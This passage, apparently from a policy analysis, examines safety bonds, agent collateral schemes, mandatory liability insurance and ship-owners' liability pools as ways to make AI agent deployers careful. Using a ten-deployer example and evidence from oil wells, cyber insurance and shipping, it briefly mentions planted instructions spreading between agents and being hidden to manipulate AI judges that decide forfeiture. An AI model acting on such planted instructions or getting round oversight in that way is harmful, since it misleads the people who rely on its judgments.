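A safety bond is money a deployer must put up before its agent starts work. It is aimed at deployers that could not pay damages later, or that would reopen under another name to avoid paying.

### Who deposits, who holds and who decides

The deployer deposits money with a holder, such as a regulator, a bank or the operator of the market where its agent will trade. Written terms state what the deployer must do. If it breaks them, it forfeits some or all of the deposit. Otherwise, it gets the money back when it leaves. Whoever judges whether a breach occurred should not be a party that would receive the forfeited money, whether that is the holder or a rival.

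The deposit doesn't have to be cash. Companies that drill for oil and gas on US federal land can provide either a personal bond, which pledges their own assets, or a surety bond, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026). With a surety bond, another company, the surety, guarantees the payment for a fee. If the surety has to pay, it can normally recover the money from the driller, so unlike an insurer it does not expect to bear the loss.

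### Why the trigger matters

Suppose each of the ten deployers forfeits its bond only when investigators trace an incident to it, and they trace one incident in four. For compliance to be worth its cost of $200,000 a year, the bond has to be $160 million. This is the same as the damages under strict liability, because the bond changes when the deployer hands over the money but not its chance of losing that money.

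Now suppose an auditor tests every deployer once a year, perhaps by sending its agent harmless planted instructions, and has a 10 per cent chance of catching one that has lapsed. If the auditor never wrongly accuses a careful deployer, complying saves a deployer an average of a tenth of the bond each year, so a $2 million bond is enough.

The table also gives the yearly cost of capital, which is what a deployer loses by being unable to use the money elsewhere. The assumed rate is 8 per cent after any interest on the deposit.

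| What triggers forfeiture | Smallest bond that makes compliance pay | Yearly cost of capital |
|---|---|---|
| An incident that investigators trace to the deployer | $160 million | $12.8 million |
| Any incident, traced or not | $40 million | $3.2 million |
| A breach that a yearly audit has a 10 per cent chance of finding | $2 million | $160,000 |
| A breach that a yearly audit has a 50 per cent chance of finding | $400,000 | $32,000 |

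Even the $2 million bond is expensive. It would cost a careful deployer $160,000 a year on top of the $200,000 for the constraint itself, or $360,000 in total. Deposits for all ten deployers would cost $1.6 million a year, more than half of the $3 million that society gains if everyone complies, and somebody would still have to pay the auditors. If better audits caught lapses 20 per cent of the time, a $1 million bond would be enough, and each deployer would save $80,000 a year that could go towards the extra testing.

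The audit also removes the reason to free-ride. A deployer would owe only a small share of the loss from an incident, but it loses its bond for its own breach, whatever the other nine do and even if no incident follows.

But a $2 million fine for failing the audit would have the same effect without tying up capital. The bond helps only when a deployer might be unable to pay the fine or might disappear before paying it. It is useful against deployers that change names, since each new name would need a new deposit. For an established company with $20 million and a known address, the audit and the fine are cheaper.

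### Bonds for mines and wells

In 1990 the economists Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed "assurance bonds" for activities whose environmental damage is hard to predict. A company would deposit the best current estimate of the largest damage it might do, and would recover the money with interest as it showed that the damage had not happened or would be smaller than estimated. The company would pay for the uncertainty and so have a reason to reduce it. This burden of proof could be harsh for ten deployers on one network. If nobody could trace an incident, a careful deployer might be unable to prove that its agent was harmless, and all ten could lose their deposits.

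Regulators have generally required bonds much smaller than the largest possible damage. The federal minimum bond covering all of an operator's wells in one state is $500,000, although Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that the government may require more from operators with a history of violations or unusually high clean-up costs. Sealing a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. The minimum bond would pay to seal 25 wells at the low end of that range, but fewer than three at the high end.

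State bonds have similar shortfalls. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that the bonds required in 11 of 13 states would not cover the average cost of sealing an orphan well, which is a well left unsealed by an owner who is now gone. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* reports that cleaning up wells in 15 states is projected to cost $151.3 billion, and that less than 2 per cent of that has been set aside.

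Coal mining has had similar problems. Since 1977, American law has required coal companies to post bonds for restoring the land they mine, but it let some financially strong companies simply promise to pay instead, and several of the largest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. *Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition* describes restoration laws as a bargain that has proved hard to enforce, and cites dozens of "zombie" mines in Kentucky.

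### What happened when Texas required bonds

In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring all oil and gas producers to post bonds. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the law's effects. The requirement took effect in March 2002, but each producer had to comply only when it next renewed its annual licence, in a month the state regulator had assigned. For a year, Boomhower could therefore compare producers that had posted a bond with others that did not yet have to.

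The smallest 80 per cent of producers cut their output by about 5 per cent once they had posted bonds. Licence renewals in earlier and later years had no measurable effect on output. Many small producers also left the industry. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* gives yearly exit rates for producers that were active before 1997. Among the smallest fifth, the rate rose from 16.5 per cent in 2001 to 28.3 per cent in 2002, while among the largest fifth it barely changed, from 7.0 to 7.1 per cent.

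The environmental record improved considerably:

- producers that went out of business had left about 16 orphan wells a month before the requirement, and left about 3 a month afterwards;
- violations of water-protection rules fell by about 25 per cent per lease;
- blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well uncontrolled, fell by 69 per cent relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

These comparisons are less reliable than the one for output, because they are mainly between Texas before the law and Texas after it. When Boomhower also compared Texas with Louisiana, the estimated fall in blowouts dropped to 51 per cent. Other Texas rule changes at the time were mostly procedural and seem unlikely to explain the improvement.

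Some of the improvement came from a change in who was drilling. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) describes the bond as a form of private insurance, priced on a driller's safety record and ability to pay for damage. The drillers with the worst environmental records left the market, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better ones, so it is hard to tell how much more careful the remaining small drillers became.

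Texas provides good evidence that bonds work against companies that could otherwise escape liability through bankruptcy, but much weaker evidence that they work against harms nobody can trace. A well stays in one place and the regulator knows which company holds the licence, so it can see when a well is left unsealed and who is responsible. When an agent passes on a planted instruction, there may be no similar evidence of the breach or of which agent committed it.

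Companies can also move a hazard to somebody with less to lose. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that American wells with low revenue were especially likely to pass to companies with low revenue, and that owners were less likely to seal wells that had changed hands. A deployer could similarly sell a risky agent to a small company. To prevent this, whoever holds the old owner's deposit could keep it until the new owner posts its own.

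### Stakes and collateral for AI agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose requiring an agent to deposit a stake before accepting a high-consequence task. A smart contract, a program that moves money when set conditions are met, would hold the stake in escrow. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the contract would pay the stake to the harmed party or an insurance pool. The market could also freeze the stake and revoke the agent's identity credentials as soon as the agent breached trust.

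This trigger combines the two in the ten-deployer example. Breaking a precise rule could count as negligence even if no harm followed, and then a moderate stake might be enough. But if the overseer acts only after a harm and has to work out which of several agents caused it, taking the stake relies on the same poor tracing as awarding damages.

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed scheme, the Agentic Risk Standard, for jobs that an agent does for a paying user. For a job such as writing a report, the user's fee stays in escrow until an evaluator confirms that the agent has delivered. Some jobs also require the user to hand over money before anyone can check the result. For these, an underwriter can offer to reimburse the user if the job fails, charging the user a premium and asking the agent's provider for collateral.

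In their example, a user called Andy wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars. The fee is $2, the premium is 20 cents and the provider's collateral is $1. If the agent loses the $10 in a way the policy covers, the provider can forfeit the collateral and the underwriter pays the rest of Andy's loss. If the provider refuses to post collateral, Andy can still go ahead, but at his own risk.

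Hua and colleagues tested the scheme in a simulation of 5,000 jobs. For a job involving M dollars, the underwriter estimates the probability of failure, p̂, and asks for collateral of

M / (1 + exp(−s × (p̂ − m))).

The collateral is half the money at stake when p̂ equals m, and s controls how sharply it rises around that point. The premium is p̂ times the amount the collateral doesn't cover, plus a percentage for the underwriter's costs and profit. With m at 0.2 and s at 10, a $1,000 job with a 15 per cent chance of failure would need collateral of $378 and a premium of $93 before the underwriter's percentage is added. At 30 per cent, the collateral would rise to $731 and the premium would fall to $81, because the provider would bear more of the loss.

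When the underwriter judged risks perfectly and charged nothing extra for costs or profit, users chose cover for 45 per cent of jobs. Their average losses fell by 61 per cent compared with a market without underwriting, but the underwriter lost money. Doubling the premium cut coverage to 13 per cent of jobs and the reduction in losses to 24 per cent. An underwriter that missed every risky job attracted more customers because its cover was cheap, and it ended $67,483 in debt.

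Failures also fell by 12 to 23 per cent, depending on the premium, because some risky jobs never took place. This does not show that collateral makes providers more careful, since each provider had a fixed chance of failure whatever it stood to lose. Hua and colleagues had assumed that providers would refuse more often when the underwriter asked for more collateral, and that the true outcome of every job would become known.

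The scheme would suit losses between an agent's provider and its user, such as a purchase the user never wanted. It would do little for outsiders such as the guesthouse owner whose calendar filled with provisional bookings. The owner had no agreement with any of the three companies, and each agent might have completed its job as specified.

### When careful deployers lose their deposits

An audit that sometimes fails careful deployers weakens the incentive and raises the cost of complying. If e is the yearly chance of such a mistake and B is the size of the bond, compliance pays when

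(0.10 − e) × B ≥ $200,000.

| Chance of wrongly failing a careful deployer | Bond needed | Yearly cost of capital | Expected yearly loss from wrongful forfeiture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2 million | $160,000 | $0 |
| 2 per cent | $2.5 million | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| 5 per cent | $4 million | $320,000 | $200,000 |
| 8 per cent | $10 million | $800,000 | $800,000 |

If a careful deployer is as likely to fail the audit as a careless one, no bond is large enough. Suppose a second, more thorough check confirms 90 per cent of real breaches but only 10 per cent of mistaken findings. With a 5 per cent error rate in the first audit, the necessary bond falls from $4 million to about $2.4 million, and a careful deployer's expected loss from mistaken findings from $200,000 a year to about $12,000.

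Tomašev and colleagues warn that people may manipulate AI judges, and they want independent bodies to supply the judges and test them strictly. A judge that reads agents' messages is exposed to the same planted instructions as the agents. A competitor could hide an instruction to find a breach, and a careless deployer could hide one to find none. If forfeiture is automatic, manipulation could take the money before anyone reviews the decision.

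A safer arrangement would let the AI judge freeze a deposit but require a person to approve its forfeiture. The delay would do a deployer little harm as long as its agent could keep working, since the deployer could not use the money anyway. Some constraints hardly need a judge, because a simple program can count an agent's requests or check whether it stopped at a halt signal. Deciding whether an agent was negligent requires much more interpretation.

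### Would bonds shut out small firms?

Bond requirements reduced oil and gas production in Texas, but Boomhower found that some of the lost production was high-cost and may have done society more harm than good. A fifth of Texas producers had annual revenue below about $27,000, so even a modest bond could be a serious expense for them.

A bond for breach is easier to adapt to small firms than a bond for harm. If the chance of detection is 10 per cent, the bond for breach has to be ten times what the deployer saves by breaking the constraint, however large the possible damage. A small business that would spend $2,000 a year to keep the constraint would need a $20,000 bond, which would cost it $1,600 a year at 8 per cent. But small firms often pay more for capital, and a surety may turn away a company with no track record. Requiring the same $2 million from everyone would exclude many small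 businesses for which a smaller bond would be enough.

### Losses larger than any deposit

Ten bonds of $2 million total $20 million, a fifth of the loss from one incident. The bonds could prevent incidents but would not fully compensate victims if one happened anyway. They may also fail to deter an unusually profitable breach. A deployer that could make $5 million by trading while other agents obeyed a halt signal would profit even after forfeiting its $2 million bond.

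*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) points out that spreading risk over many agents does not remove the risk of a common failure, such as a bad update to a model they all use. A surety that had guaranteed the bonds of ten deployers using that model might have to pay out on all ten at once.

Catastrophe bonds could raise larger sums, but unlike safety bonds, they use investors' money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes them for leading AI developers. Investors would place money in a separate legal entity, and the developer would pay them a yearly return. If a specified disaster occurred, the entity would use the money to pay for the damage, and investors would lose some or all of their money. The article estimates that five developers paying $10 million a year each could support a fund of $350 million to $500 million. An AI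 disaster would probably also lower AI companies' share prices, which may make these bonds less attractive to investors than hurricane bonds.

The entity could pay out after a court decision, which would be accurate but slow, or after a measurable event, which would be faster but hard to define well. Each developer could write its own definition of the event, and investors could demand a higher return if they found it vague. The entity could also pay out whenever AI-related losses across the industry passed a set amount. Nobody would then have to trace the harm to one developer, but AI Frontiers acknowledges that sharing the cost could weaken each developer's incentive to be safe. It suggests tying each developer's coupon to independent assessments of its safety.

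Suppose the ten deployers jointly sponsor a $100 million bond that pays out after any incident, and each pays a tenth of the coupon. The article assumes that investors would want a coupon of five to seven times the expected loss. One deployer's compliance lowers the expected loss by $500,000 a year and, if investors can see who complies, lowers the coupon by $2.5 million to $3.5 million. That deployer's tenth of the saving is $250,000 to $350,000, more than the $200,000 that compliance costs. Compliance is worthwhile despite the small share because investors demand such a high return.

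This works only if investors can observe compliance. If they recognise it one time in ten, the deployer saves at most $35,000. The deployers would also have little reason to sponsor the bond voluntarily. If all ten complied, each would pay $500,000 to $700,000 a year for the bond, but would expect to pay only $25,000 in damages when tracing is poor and each owes a tenth of the loss. Regulators would probably have to require the bond, and AI Frontiers suggests they could make it a condition of a developer's licence.

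## Would mandatory insurance make deployers more careful?

A safety bond puts a deployer's own money at risk, whereas with liability insurance the deployer pays a yearly premium and the insurer pays the damages. Requiring every deployer to carry this insurance would help victims collect from companies with few assets. Its effect on how careful deployers are is harder to predict, because insured deployers have less to lose from an incident, but their insurers have a reason to monitor them.

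### What cover takes away and what an insurer can put back

Suppose investigators can trace one of the ten deployers half the time, and that deployer then owes the whole $100 million. Keeping the constraint saves it $250,000 a year in expected damages and costs $200,000, so it complies. It then buys full cover from an insurer that can't see whether it complies. Because the premium is the same either way, compliance no longer saves it money, and it stops complying. A deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder still pays, would preserve the incentive only if it were at least $80 million, so the policy would cover at most $20 million of the loss.

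An insurer that can see compliance can charge a careful deployer $250,000 less, which restores the full incentive to comply. Insurance can even make deployers more careful than liability alone would. A deployer with only $20 million in assets saves $50,000 a year by complying, because it can't lose more than it has. If the law makes it carry $100 million of cover and the insurer can observe its care, the discount is again $250,000 and it complies. Shavell's 2005 paper on compulsory cover reached the same general conclusion, that insurance requirements tend to improve care if insurers can observe it and reduce it otherwise.

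Trout says insurance has a "net regulatory effect" when insurers' efforts to reduce losses outweigh the moral hazard that cover creates. This effect can be larger where incentives were poor to begin with. Insurers can vary premiums with risk, inspect policyholders, refuse cover to those without certain precautions, reject claims from those that broke the terms, and pay for safety research.

The evidence is mixed. One study Trout collects found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful. Another found that drivers who let an insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were already safer than average, and then became 30 per cent safer. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution seems to help little or do harm, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to reduce spills and leaks.

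*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from medicine. When premiums rose in the 1970s, American malpractice insurers and anaesthetists began to pool their records of claims. They used the records to develop safer practices, which insurers rewarded with premium cuts of 15 to 25 per cent. Deaths under anaesthetic fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Medicine improved in other ways over those decades, so the insurers weren't responsible for the whole fall. Such deaths are also much easier to trace than a harm that passes between several companies' agents.

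### An insurer prices claims, not harm

In the original figures, investigators trace each deployer one time in four, and a traced deployer owes a tenth of the loss. If all ten lapse, each expects to pay $150,000 a year in damages. A fair premium, with nothing added for the insurer's costs or profit, is therefore also $150,000. That is 1.5 per cent of the $10 million of cover each deployer needs, which is within the 0.3 to 3 per cent that Trout gives as typical of professional liability cover for technology companies.

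A deployer that complies lowers its insurer's expected claims by $12,500, so a fair premium can fall by only that much. Liability alone gave the deployer the same incentive, and compliance still costs $200,000. The insurer also has to find out which deployers comply. It has no reason to spend more than $12,500 a year checking each one, and that may not pay for much more than a questionnaire.

Xu and colleagues build this limit into their method for pricing agents' work. They multiply the chance that a task leads to a claim by the amount the policy would pay, then by a factor for how firmly the record ties the loss to the agent's actions. Halving that factor halves the expected claim, although the harm is the same, so the insurer has less reason to require precautions. Suppose an action has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100,000 of damage, and a human review that would prevent the damage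 costs $400. The review benefits society because it prevents an expected loss of $1,000. But if only a quarter of such losses can be attributed to the agent, the insurer expects to save only $250 in claims, which is less than the review costs, and lets the action go ahead without it.

An insurer that covers several deployers has a stronger incentive to encourage compliance. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) compares this to insuring a street of houses. A fireproof house also protects its neighbours. Its owner gains nothing from protecting them, but an insurer that covers the whole street does. Similarly, an insurer that covers all ten deployers saves on all ten policies when one of them complies.

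| Deployers that one insurer covers | Yearly fall in its claims when one complies | Attribution probability needed to justify the $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,500 | Impossible |
| 4 | $50,000 | 1 |
| 5 | $62,500 | 0.8 |
| 8 | $100,000 | 0.5 |
| 10 | $125,000 | 0.4 |

A single insurer is thus in the same position as a company that ran all ten agents. At an attribution probability of 0.25, the insurer could afford to give each compliant deployer a $125,000 rebate, but the deployer would still be $75,000 short.

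Insurance can also pass on a stronger incentive if the law supplies one. Under joint liability with care as a defence, a deployer that lapses alongside nine others expects to owe about $566,000 a year if investigators trace each deployer independently. An insurer that could recognise compliance would charge a careless deployer about that much more than a careful one. In comments on a draft California policy report, Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurance without liability probably won't make companies bear the costs they cause.

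### Conditions can do more than discounts

An insurer can also refuse to cover a deployer that stops following the safety constraint. If insurance is mandatory, that deployer must then comply or stop running its agent. It will comply, whatever the size of the discount, as long as the agent earns enough to pay for both the constraint and the premium.

Competition between insurers undermines this threat. A deployer that complies pays $200,000 for the constraint and $137,500 for its premium, or $337,500 in total. A rival insurer that doesn't check for the constraint can cover the same deployer for $150,000. The strict insurer loses its customers, even though it has priced the risk correctly.

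A single insurer doesn't have that problem. Suppose a regulator has fixed the year's premium at $150,000. Forcing a deployer to comply saves the insurer $125,000 in claims, while the deployer bears the $200,000 cost. The insurer will therefore insist on compliance if inspecting a deployer costs less than $125,000, even with poor tracing. This is the best result that insurance gives in the example, and it comes from the insurer's power to impose costs on its customers. The insurer could also use that power to require precautions that cost more than they are worth, so somebody would have to review its conditions.

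### What cyber insurance did for security

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, and its early supporters hoped for much the same benefits. According to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), the market grew after California's 2002 law on reporting data breaches led to lawsuits against companies that had lost personal information. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security convened experts to discuss how to expand it. The theory was that insurers would learn from claims which defences worked and reward the companies that used them.

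Most cyber insurers never learned to judge how secure a company was. They relied on long questionnaires, which can show that a company encrypts its data but not how well. Many set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security paid about the same as before. Some avoided collecting details of incidents because plaintiffs might obtain the records and use them against policyholders. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to have the same problems, since AI systems are harder to assess than ordinary computer networks and data on past losses goes out of date faster. They want governments to require audits, tests and incident reports instead of waiting for insurers to act.

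Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan policyholders' systems continuously, partly through arrangements with cloud providers, and generally require controls such as a second proof of identity at login. Test attacks on an AI system are also fairly cheap, so an insurer could audit a deployer's agent before covering it.

Trout adds that cyber insurance has been profitable even in years with very large attacks. In 2017, American cyber insurers' losses were 32.4 per cent of premiums, even though the NotPetya attack cost insurers worldwide about $3 billion. But as he acknowledges, this shows only that insurers charged enough in total. An insurer can profit from badly protected companies by charging them all a high price.

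Trout and colleagues suggest that if insurers had been made to insist on minimum requirements sooner, they could have spread controls such as the second login check much earlier and reduced the ransomware surge of 2020 and 2021. Competition for customers had made it harder for insurers to insist on such requirements. On this evidence, insurers can eventually raise the minimum standard of care, but Schwarcz and Wolff are right that it may take a very long time.

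Trout's other reply is that even crude premiums discourage excessive activity. This helps when the deployer has too few assets to worry about damages, but for a company that could pay, liability alone would have the same effect. And if all ten lapse, the expected harm averages $600,000 per agent, four times the $150,000 premium.

The most worrying part of the cyber insurance record is that insurers sometimes hired lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating proof of negligence. In the ten-deployer example, full compliance would save a single insurer $1.25 million a year in claims and cost the deployers $2 million in total. If no one complied but good lawyers halved the attribution probability to 0.125, the insurer would save $750,000, and the lawyers might cost much less than $2 million. Both Trout and his opponents therefore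 support disclosure rules, which also limit the damage an insurer can do by making harms harder to trace.

### Why one faulty model is hard to insure

Insurance works best when policyholders have their accidents at different times. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect 100 a year, and in about 95 years out of 100 the number will be between 80 and 120. Premiums of $10,000 per policy, plus a modest reserve, are enough to cover the claims.

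Now suppose all 10,000 policyholders run agents on the same model, and the only danger is a fault in that model. In 99 years out of 100 there are no claims. In the remaining year, the insurer owes $10 billion and has collected $100 million in premiums. Selling more policies raises the premiums and the possible loss together, so it doesn't help. Xu and colleagues show this with a formula. If q is the yearly chance of a common failure, the variance of the average claim never falls below

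q × (1 − q) × (average claim in a bad year − average claim in a normal year)²,

however many policies the insurer sells. Here that leaves a standard deviation of about $99,500 per policy, almost ten times the premium.

Real markets lie somewhere between these cases. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for more than 80 per cent of deployments. They also report some protection, because each supplier offers several families of models that tend to fail in different ways, and most companies that build on a model keep a second supplier ready. A backup helps during an outage but may not help with a planted instruction that spreads between agents before anyone notices.

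Interaction harms create another difficulty because one incident can produce a claim against each of the ten deployers. If investigators identify either all ten or none, one insurer covering them all has a 1.5 per cent chance each year of paying $100 million, and would need about 67 years of premiums to collect that much. Using a single insurer gives it the most reason to demand care, but also concentrates the loss. Reinsurers, which insure insurers, could pool this risk with unrelated ones such as storms and shipwrecks, but they would charge for it.

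Insurers can protect themselves by capping payouts or by excluding failures that start with a supplier's model. But enforcing an exclusion requires tracing the error to its source, and Trout and colleagues point out that a claims adjuster can't do this without adequate logs. Poor tracing then leads to a second dispute, between the deployer and its insurer.

### What insurers offer in 2026

Most insurance cover for AI agents is unintended. Trout and colleagues say that as of March 2026 more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to agents was "silent", meaning that it came from older policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. A deployer with silent cover gets no discount for care because the insurer hasn't priced the risk.

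Insurers are starting to remove this cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. Lawsuits have probably hastened the change. Trout and colleagues count about 800 AI-related suits by US consumers in 2025, up 140 per cent from 2024. An exclusion makes the deployer bear its own losses again, which removes the moral hazard but leaves victims dependent on the deployer's assets for compensation.

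Specialised cover is available, but limits are in the tens of millions of dollars. Trout names four start-ups that provide it or help insurers price it: Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and his own employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer cover in the billions by 2030 if they share incident data, agree on standards and test agents regularly. Many of its contributors work for insurers or brokers that would sell such cover.

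Outside experts disagree about whether AI risks can be insured. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites an assessment that generative AI fails three of the industry's nine usual tests of insurability and strains five more. CSIS considers the worst failure to be that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that such concerns will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because cyber insurance also began with tiny amounts of cover. They put the cyber insurance market at $16.6 billion in the United States alone, while Trout and colleagues give about $16 billion for the whole world, so the two figures can't be measuring the same thing. A large market would show that companies can buy protection, but it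 wouldn't show that they take more care.

Recent AI laws have mostly let companies decide whether to buy insurance. California's AB 316 and the European Union's product liability directive address who owes damages but don't require insurance. California's S.B. 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) contrasts it with an earlier bill that focused on liability. Self-driving cars are a partial exception. A manufacturer that tests them on California's public roads must show that it has $5 million in insurance, a bond or its own funds.

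### A mandate for developers instead

Trout strongly supports regulation by insurance but doesn't think deployers should have to buy it. He expects little from a mandate that covers many developers and deployers, includes small everyday accidents and requires around $100 million of cover. He thinks insurers would compete for customers, learn about the risk by waiting for claims, and give each of their many policyholders little attention. People in the industry told him that insurers pay disproportionate attention to policies above roughly $100 million, and each of the ten deployers needs only $10 million. He also expects the largest companies to avoid outside scrutiny altogether by using "captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent.

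He would instead require a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, with no captives and no exclusion of the worst cases. Insurers told him they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, but he expects the market to fail much beyond $500 million. At those rates, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. So he wants developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, as nuclear operators did. If they refuse, the government would make insurers set up a joint company to provide the cover. Either body would have good reason to inspect developers closely, because it would have few customers and could face very large claims.

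His employer might gain from a larger insurance market, although the broad mandate he rejects would probably bring the company more customers than the narrow one. He says the company did not fund the research.

The proposal makes sense for a disaster that investigators can trace to one developer's model, but it is less convincing for harms that arise between agents. If investigators can trace only one in twenty incidents to a developer, its insurer will expect few claims and won't pay for much inspection. Trout himself concedes that regulation by insurance "always struggles with diffuse harms". Strict liability for developers would help, but someone would still have to show that the developer's model was involved.

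Trout would prefer a mutual to the joint company because a mutual's members benefit from cheaper premiums and can put pressure on one another. But when attribution is low, the example of the ten deployers gives a reason to prefer the joint company. If the deployers owned their insurer, they would pay $2 million a year for compliance to save $1.25 million in claims, so they would vote against requiring it. A mutual acts in its members' interests, and most of the people this constraint protects are not members. An independent insurer with fixed premiums would save the same $1.25 million while the deployers paid for compliance, so it would require them to comply.

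## Can the whole group be made to pay, through liability pools or group charges?

A mutual owned by the ten deployers would vote against requiring the constraint, because it would seldom have to pay for an incident. It would pay far more often if victims only had to prove that the harm came from one of its members. That is much easier than proving which one. If a planted instruction circulated only on the deployers' network, for example, a copy in any agent's log points to the group, even if nobody can reconstruct the path it took. Suppose investigators can link an incident to the group nine times in ten. (This figure is invented, like the others in the example.)

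A law could make the whole group pay in two ways. Under a liability pool, members contribute to a fund that compensates victims no matter which member caused the harm, so the members split the cost of each loss. Under a group charge, every member owes a payment when the group's total harm passes a limit, and each member's payment can be as large as the whole loss.

### What a pool changes

Suppose the ten deployers contribute equally to a pool that pays $100 million after any incident linked to the group. When one deployer complies, the pool's expected payments fall by 0.005 × 0.9 × $100 million, or $450,000 a year. The deployer's own contributions fall by a tenth of that, or $45,000. That is more than the $12,500 it saved when investigators had to trace the incident to it alone, but compliance costs $200,000, so the deployer still gains by not complying. Holmstrom's theorem still applies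 because the contributions add up to the loss.

The members' common interest does change, however. Each member expects to contribute $540,000 a year if all ten lapse. If all ten comply, each expects to spend $290,000, made up of a $90,000 contribution and $200,000 for the constraint. Compliance by all ten would therefore leave every member $250,000 better off, so the members would vote to require it and would pay something for inspectors to enforce it. This holds as long as investigators could link at least 40 per cent of incidents to the group.

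A member that breaks the pool's rule saves $200,000 but pays $45,000 more in its own contributions, a gain of $155,000. If inspectors catch one lapse in ten each year, the penalty has to be at least $1.55 million to offset that gain. The pool could charge this as an extra contribution, or it could expel the member if membership is worth that much to it. The threat of expulsion works like a safety bond that ties up no money, but only if an expelled deployer can't join another pool or operate without one.

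### Do ship-owners' clubs police their members?

Ship-owners have run pools of this kind since 1855. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) traces the pools to a British law of 1854 that exposed ship-owners to new claims for injuries and damage. Ordinary marine insurers did not want to cover these claims, so ship-owners formed clubs to cover one another. Twelve of these "protection and indemnity" clubs now insure about 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage against claims by third parties.

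The clubs also share large claims among themselves. In the 2026/27 insurance year, according to the UK P&I Club (2025), a club pays the first $10 million of any claim alone, all twelve share the next $90 million, and outside reinsurers cover most of the rest, up to $3.35 billion. According to the American Club, another of the twelve, each club's share of the amount between $10 million and $50 million depends on its tonnage, premiums and claims record. Between $50 million and $100 million, the club whose member caused the loss pays 7.5 per cent, and all the clubs split the remainder according to tonnage.

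These rules make the responsible club pay more than it would under an equal division. If a club has an 8 per cent share of both layers, a $100 million claim against one of its members costs the club about $21 million. A bad record also raises a club's share of later claims. West P&I's *Report and Accounts 2026* (2026) puts West's share of the pool at 7.63 per cent and describes this as comparatively low because of the club's recent good results.

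An individual ship-owner's share is much smaller. The Shipowners' Club, which insures mainly smaller vessels, had 8,671 members in 2024, so a member who causes a large claim bears hardly any of it through the club's shared costs. The club therefore has to influence its members in other ways, mainly through premiums, inspections and refusals.

Clubs do inspect some of their ships. Shipowners' Club's *Annual Report 2024* appears to show 461 condition surveys against 35,733 insured vessels, about one vessel in 78. If the ten deployers' pool inspected that rarely and at random, it would need a penalty of about $12 million to deter a lapse. But the clubs don't choose ships at random. West P&I's *Condition surveys* requires a survey of any ship at least ten years old before it can join. A casualty or a detention by port inspectors, which members must report to the club, can lead to another survey.

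The clubs also shed members who are poor risks. The UK P&I Club said after its 2025 renewals that its underwriting had led some "underperforming tonnage" to leave, according to Maritime Professional's *UK P&I Club Successfully Completes 2025 P&I Renewal*. A ship-owner can't easily escape by moving to a more lenient club, because the clubs limit competition between themselves. Their *International Group Agreement 2023* has rules about the rate charged by a ship's current club. Without such rules, members could use the threat of moving to another club to bargain for better terms, as deployers could with competing insurers.

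It is less certain how much safer this makes shipping, partly because port authorities and the countries where ships are registered also inspect them. *Mutual risk* (Bennett, 2001) treated the question of how the owners' shared interest in low claims leads to care on individual ships as an open problem. A master's thesis, *Mutuality in P&I Insurance* (Müntzing, 2009), found no particular advantage in the mutual form for spotting bad risks before they join. The clubs are good evidence that a pool will pay for inspections and exclude members, but weaker evidence that this prevents accidents.

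Careful owners also share the largest losses. In March 2024 the container ship Dali struck and destroyed Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge. The clubs now expect the claim to exceed $2.8 billion, the largest in their history, Rosanes reports in *MV Dali pushes P&I market into uncharted overspill territory*. The claim used up the main reinsurance and entered a higher layer that no earlier claim had reached. One reinsurer at first refused to pay $180 million, and the clubs covered the gap until it agreed. They have not yet had to ask members for extra money.

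Container ship owners will pay 15 per cent more per ton for reinsurance in 2026/27, an increase the UK P&I Club attributes to recent losses. For a ship of 100,000 gross tons, that adds about $13,000 a year, whether or not its owner is careful.

Ship-owners pool claims because some are too large for one owner to pay. They rarely have trouble finding out whose ship was involved, as when a ship hits a bridge. A pool of AI agent deployers would also have to cover large claims, but it would have to handle incidents that no one can trace to a member as well.

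### The nuclear industry's shared bill

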